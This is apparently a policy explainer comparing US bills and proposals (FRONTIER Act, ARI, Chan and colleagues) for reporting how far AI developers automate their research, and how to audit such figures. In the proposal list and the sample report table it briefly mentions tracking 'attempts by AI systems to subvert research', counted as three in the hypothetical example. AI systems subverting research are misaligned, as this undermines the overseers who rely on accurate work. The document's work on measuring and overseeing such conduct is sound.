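LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. PRIA's legislation-tracking page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists that bill as introduced. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

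### Public or confidential reporting

Fist and colleagues want developers to publish figures on AI R&D automation so that outside experts can study the trends. Their long list includes how much computing power is used for experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed. It also includes how often people review each type of task or intervene in it, and how much better a company's internal models perform than its public ones.

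Under one proposal, companies would continue to decide for themselves whether to publish how much of their output comes from AI. Employees and industry bodies would press them to do so. Companies normally published details of their AI work until a few years ago. In 2020, for instance, OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail. Under the same proposal, Congress would protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose only how they manage risks, any safety incidents, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. OpenAI has instead called for a requirement that companies track AI's share of their output and make it public. The advantage of a requirement is that a company could not stop publishing a figure when it became embarrassing.

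The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) favours mandatory reports that are mostly confidential. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* adapts the rules for listed companies, which report to investors every quarter and file extra notices after major events. Developers would send the government a quarterly report on the automation of their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The public would get summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report that combines all the companies' data.

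ARI bases the reports on quantities that an examiner can check. The main ones are the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each research category and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Estimates such as the number of researcher-hours AI replaced would only supplement these. ARI's plan starts from the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but the regulator would review it on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

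Chan and colleagues divide the work among three groups. Companies would track the widest set of measures for their own use, including whether AI is automating safety research as quickly as research on capabilities. Governments would receive a few sensitive measures in confidence: how companies use computing power, the capital share of spending, the role of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Outside organisations would estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software that every company could use.

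Outside auditors may soon start work without any of these proposals becoming law. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December, a deadline that implements a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The announced commitments concern safety teams, audits and internal controls. The auditors would examine a figure for AI R&D automation only if the January standards or a company's contract with its auditor required one, and so far there is no sign that either will.

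### The proposals side by side

| Rule or proposal | Who reports | Quantity | To whom | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Listed companies | Anything material | Investors | SEC and courts, mostly afterwards | In force |
| SEC committee's plan | Listed companies | Definition of AI, board oversight, material uses | Investors | SEC | Advice, opposed by the chairman |
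| Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies | Layoffs, hires and unfilled posts due to AI | Department of Labor | No audit | Bill |
| Goldschlag | Sampled firms and workers | AI use, effects on jobs | Statistical agencies | Agencies, by matching records | Proposal |
| SB 53 | Large AI developers | Risks, including from internal use | Public and state government | No required audit | In force |
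| FRONTIER Act | Large AI developers | Risks from internal use | Department of Commerce | Outside auditors | Bill in committee |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers in federal testing | Metrics they already keep, work without human review | Federal evaluators, on request | Evaluators test the model, not the metrics | Bill |
| Fist and colleagues | AI developers | Wide range of research metrics | Public | Outside experts | Proposal, voluntary |
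| ARI | Largest AI developers | Computing for autonomous work, human review | Government, with some public summaries | Government examiners | Proposal |
| Chan and colleagues | AI developers | Computing use, capital share, high-stakes decisions, subversion | Government, in confidence | Partly outside estimates | Proposal |
| White House accord | Six companies | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Outside auditors | Voluntary commitment |

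Only ARI's plan combines a defined measure of AI R&D automation, a legal duty to report it and an examiner who can inspect the records. It is also among the furthest from becoming law because it has no statutory language yet.

### Why a company might report a high or low figure

A company that sells AI, or wants investors to see it as a leader in using AI, benefits from reporting a high figure. The same company benefits from reporting a low figure if a high one would trigger expensive security measures, a pause or closer supervision. It may be able to report either figure without lying.

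Suppose a developer's safeguards take effect at a research speed-up of 2, and its records support a figure of 1.7 under one reasonable method and 2.3 under another. The developer could report 2.3 to investors and 1.7 to the regulator. Requiring it to choose the method before seeing the results, and to give both audiences the same figure, would remove most of this freedom. If reports to the regulator were confidential, only the regulator could notice that the two figures differed.

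Companies can also choose which results to release. Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong results willingly, because they help with marketing and recruitment, but to leave out weak ones. They also note that a company has a reason not to publish a trial in which people and AI together did much better than AI alone, because the result could undermine its claims for its agents.

Companies can have reasons to overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. One might blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another might deny AI's role to avoid a public backlash. A confidential statistical survey reduces both incentives, because nobody outside the statistical agency sees an individual firm's answer.

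The definition of human review could be especially easy to exploit. A developer that wanted to report little unreviewed work could have an employee approve agents' outputs in batches of a thousand. ARI tries to prevent this with a test of meaningful oversight, based on whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess each action and can intervene before others build on it. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day and together approve 7,200 outputs in that time, they have an average of 30 seconds for each. The company could truthfully report that people reviewed everything, but with so little time, most of the reviews would have been superficial.

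### Ways to check the figures

An **audit** can test a reported figure against a sample of records. If a developer reports that people reviewed 90 percent of its agents' outputs, an auditor could draw 200 outputs at random and look for evidence of review. If 150 had it, the estimate would be 75 percent, with a margin of error of about six points, and the auditor could reject the claim. This takes much less time than checking every output, but the auditor has to draw the sample because the developer could pick its best cases.

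Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would check once a year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. Neither the auditor nor the organisation would have to check a figure for AI R&D automation unless the framework or the assessment relied on one. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the public reports that accompany new models but not in the quarterly summaries, although other federal law already punishes knowingly false statements to the government.

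Auditors also need independence and access. The bill would ban financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor and stop the developer from tying the auditor's payment to the result. The developer could still choose the auditor, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. ARI would start with government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. If it later allowed private auditors, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, which would eventually choose one of each developer's two auditors. ARI's approach would give auditors less reason to please the companies they examine, but it depends on the government hiring enough people who understand AI research.

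**Common definitions** matter as much as audits, because an auditor can confirm that a company applied its own formula correctly without making the result comparable with other companies' figures. In November 2025, for example, the US Census Bureau's biweekly business survey switched from asking whether firms used AI "in the production of goods and services" to asking whether they used it in "any business function". According to Goldschlag, the change raised the measured share of firms using AI from 10 to 17 percent. Estimates of that share for 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent across different sources.

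Definitions will have to change as AI does. When a definition changes, companies could report the old and new measures together for a year so that readers know how much of any jump in the reported figure came from the new definition.

**Third-party surveys** can ask every company the same question and keep the answers anonymous. They work best across a broad range of companies. The Census Bureau's biweekly survey has a response rate of only about 10 to 15 percent, but its sample is large enough to give a useful national figure. The bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality. Confidentiality would be much harder to protect in a survey of the few frontier developers. If an average covered only two companies, each could work out the other's answer from its own.

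Private data can fill some gaps. Payment records from companies such as Ramp show which firms buy AI, but Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. Goldschlag also warns that a private provider can stop publishing its data whenever publishing is no longer profitable.

**Cross-checks against spending and computing power** can expose inconsistent figures. Suppose a developer spends $350 million on research computing in a quarter and reports that autonomous agents used 20 percent of it, or $70 million. The agents' logged use, priced at the company's own cost per token, should come to about $70 million. If it comes to only $25 million, either the logs are incomplete or the company counted work that people directed. The $350 million total should also be consistent with the company's cloud bills and the number of chips it owns.

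This check measures how much computing power agents used, but not how much they achieved. It is also easier for a regulator than for the public, because outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power from leases, chip sales and energy use but can seldom tell how much of it runs research agents. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to develop technology for verifying claims about how computing power is used, including a data centre designed to let outsiders check its use. Developing this technology would take longer than writing a reporting rule.

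### Objections and replies

**Trade secrets** are the most serious objection to public reporting. Rivals could infer which methods a developer thinks are working from how it divides computing power between training, experiments and research agents. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading developers in the US and China probably already understand the general technical facts, and that the public interest in company-level figures is exceptionally strong. They accept that details of new breakthroughs may need to stay private.

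The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact what they publish, but they would have to justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the government a complete copy. ARI would exempt trade secrets in its filings from freedom-of-information requests. These protections seem adequate for reports to a regulator, but outside researchers could face the same difficulty as readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

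**Staff privacy** is a problem mainly for time-tracking software, which would also record private messages and idle time. Managers might use the records to judge individuals. A company could report only totals for large teams and delete the individual records. Instead of tracking time, it could also use the logs of its AI agents, which already exist and contain much less information about any one person, but those logs would miss the work people do without AI.

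**Cost** is a weak objection to requiring disclosure from the largest developers. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the uses of computing power and the capital share relatively easy to track. If reporting took five full-time employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $2 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the annual AI spending of a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. For a company with 20 employees, even a short quarterly report could be a real burden, which is a good reason to use sample surveys and existing payroll records for ordinary firms.

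Critics can also object that a single percentage would suggest false precision. The simplest reply is to require a range and a description of the method, as the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act partly does. ARI's preference for auditable quantities also helps, but an exact quantity can still mislead. Suppose research agents use 20 percent of a developer's computing power, and a new model does the same research with half the computing power. If the developer's other computing use stays the same, the agents' share falls to 11 percent even though they do as much work as before. A regulator would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed and how difficult they were.

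**Targets that distort behaviour** are harder to deal with. Amazon's ranking of employees by token use shows how quickly people can start using AI just to raise a number. A regulatory threshold could have the opposite effect. For example, a developer might add needless human steps to work that AI could do alone. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which should make honesty less risky. But the reports could still lead to stricter reporting or future standards, so developers would still have some reason to prefer low figures. Tracking several measures together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, makes manipulation harder because a company would have to distort all of them consistently.

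### What a minimal comparable report would contain

The proposals overlap enough to suggest a short quarterly report for AI developers. The example entries are for a hypothetical company that spends $2 billion a year on research and development.

| Field | Example entry for one quarter | Proposal it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All research staff and all models, including unreleased ones | ARI |
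| R&D spending and the part spent on computing | $500 million, including $350 million on computing | Chan and colleagues |
| Number of research staff | 800 | Chan and colleagues |
| Share of R&D computing used for autonomous work | 7%, divided by type of research | ARI |
| Share of autonomous outputs that a person examined | 60%, from a random sample of 1,000 | ARI |
| Scores of the best internal and public models on the same tests | 71% and 64% | Fist and colleagues |
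| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Three, with the severity of each | Chan and colleagues |
| Methods behind the estimates | Formulas, data sources and changes since the last report | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
| Who checked the report | Name of the auditor and any records the auditor could not see | FRONTIER Act |

An ordinary company could report once a year and include only its definition of AI, its direct spending on AI, how it mainly uses AI in its operations and products, and any hires or layoffs it attributes to AI, with its reasoning.
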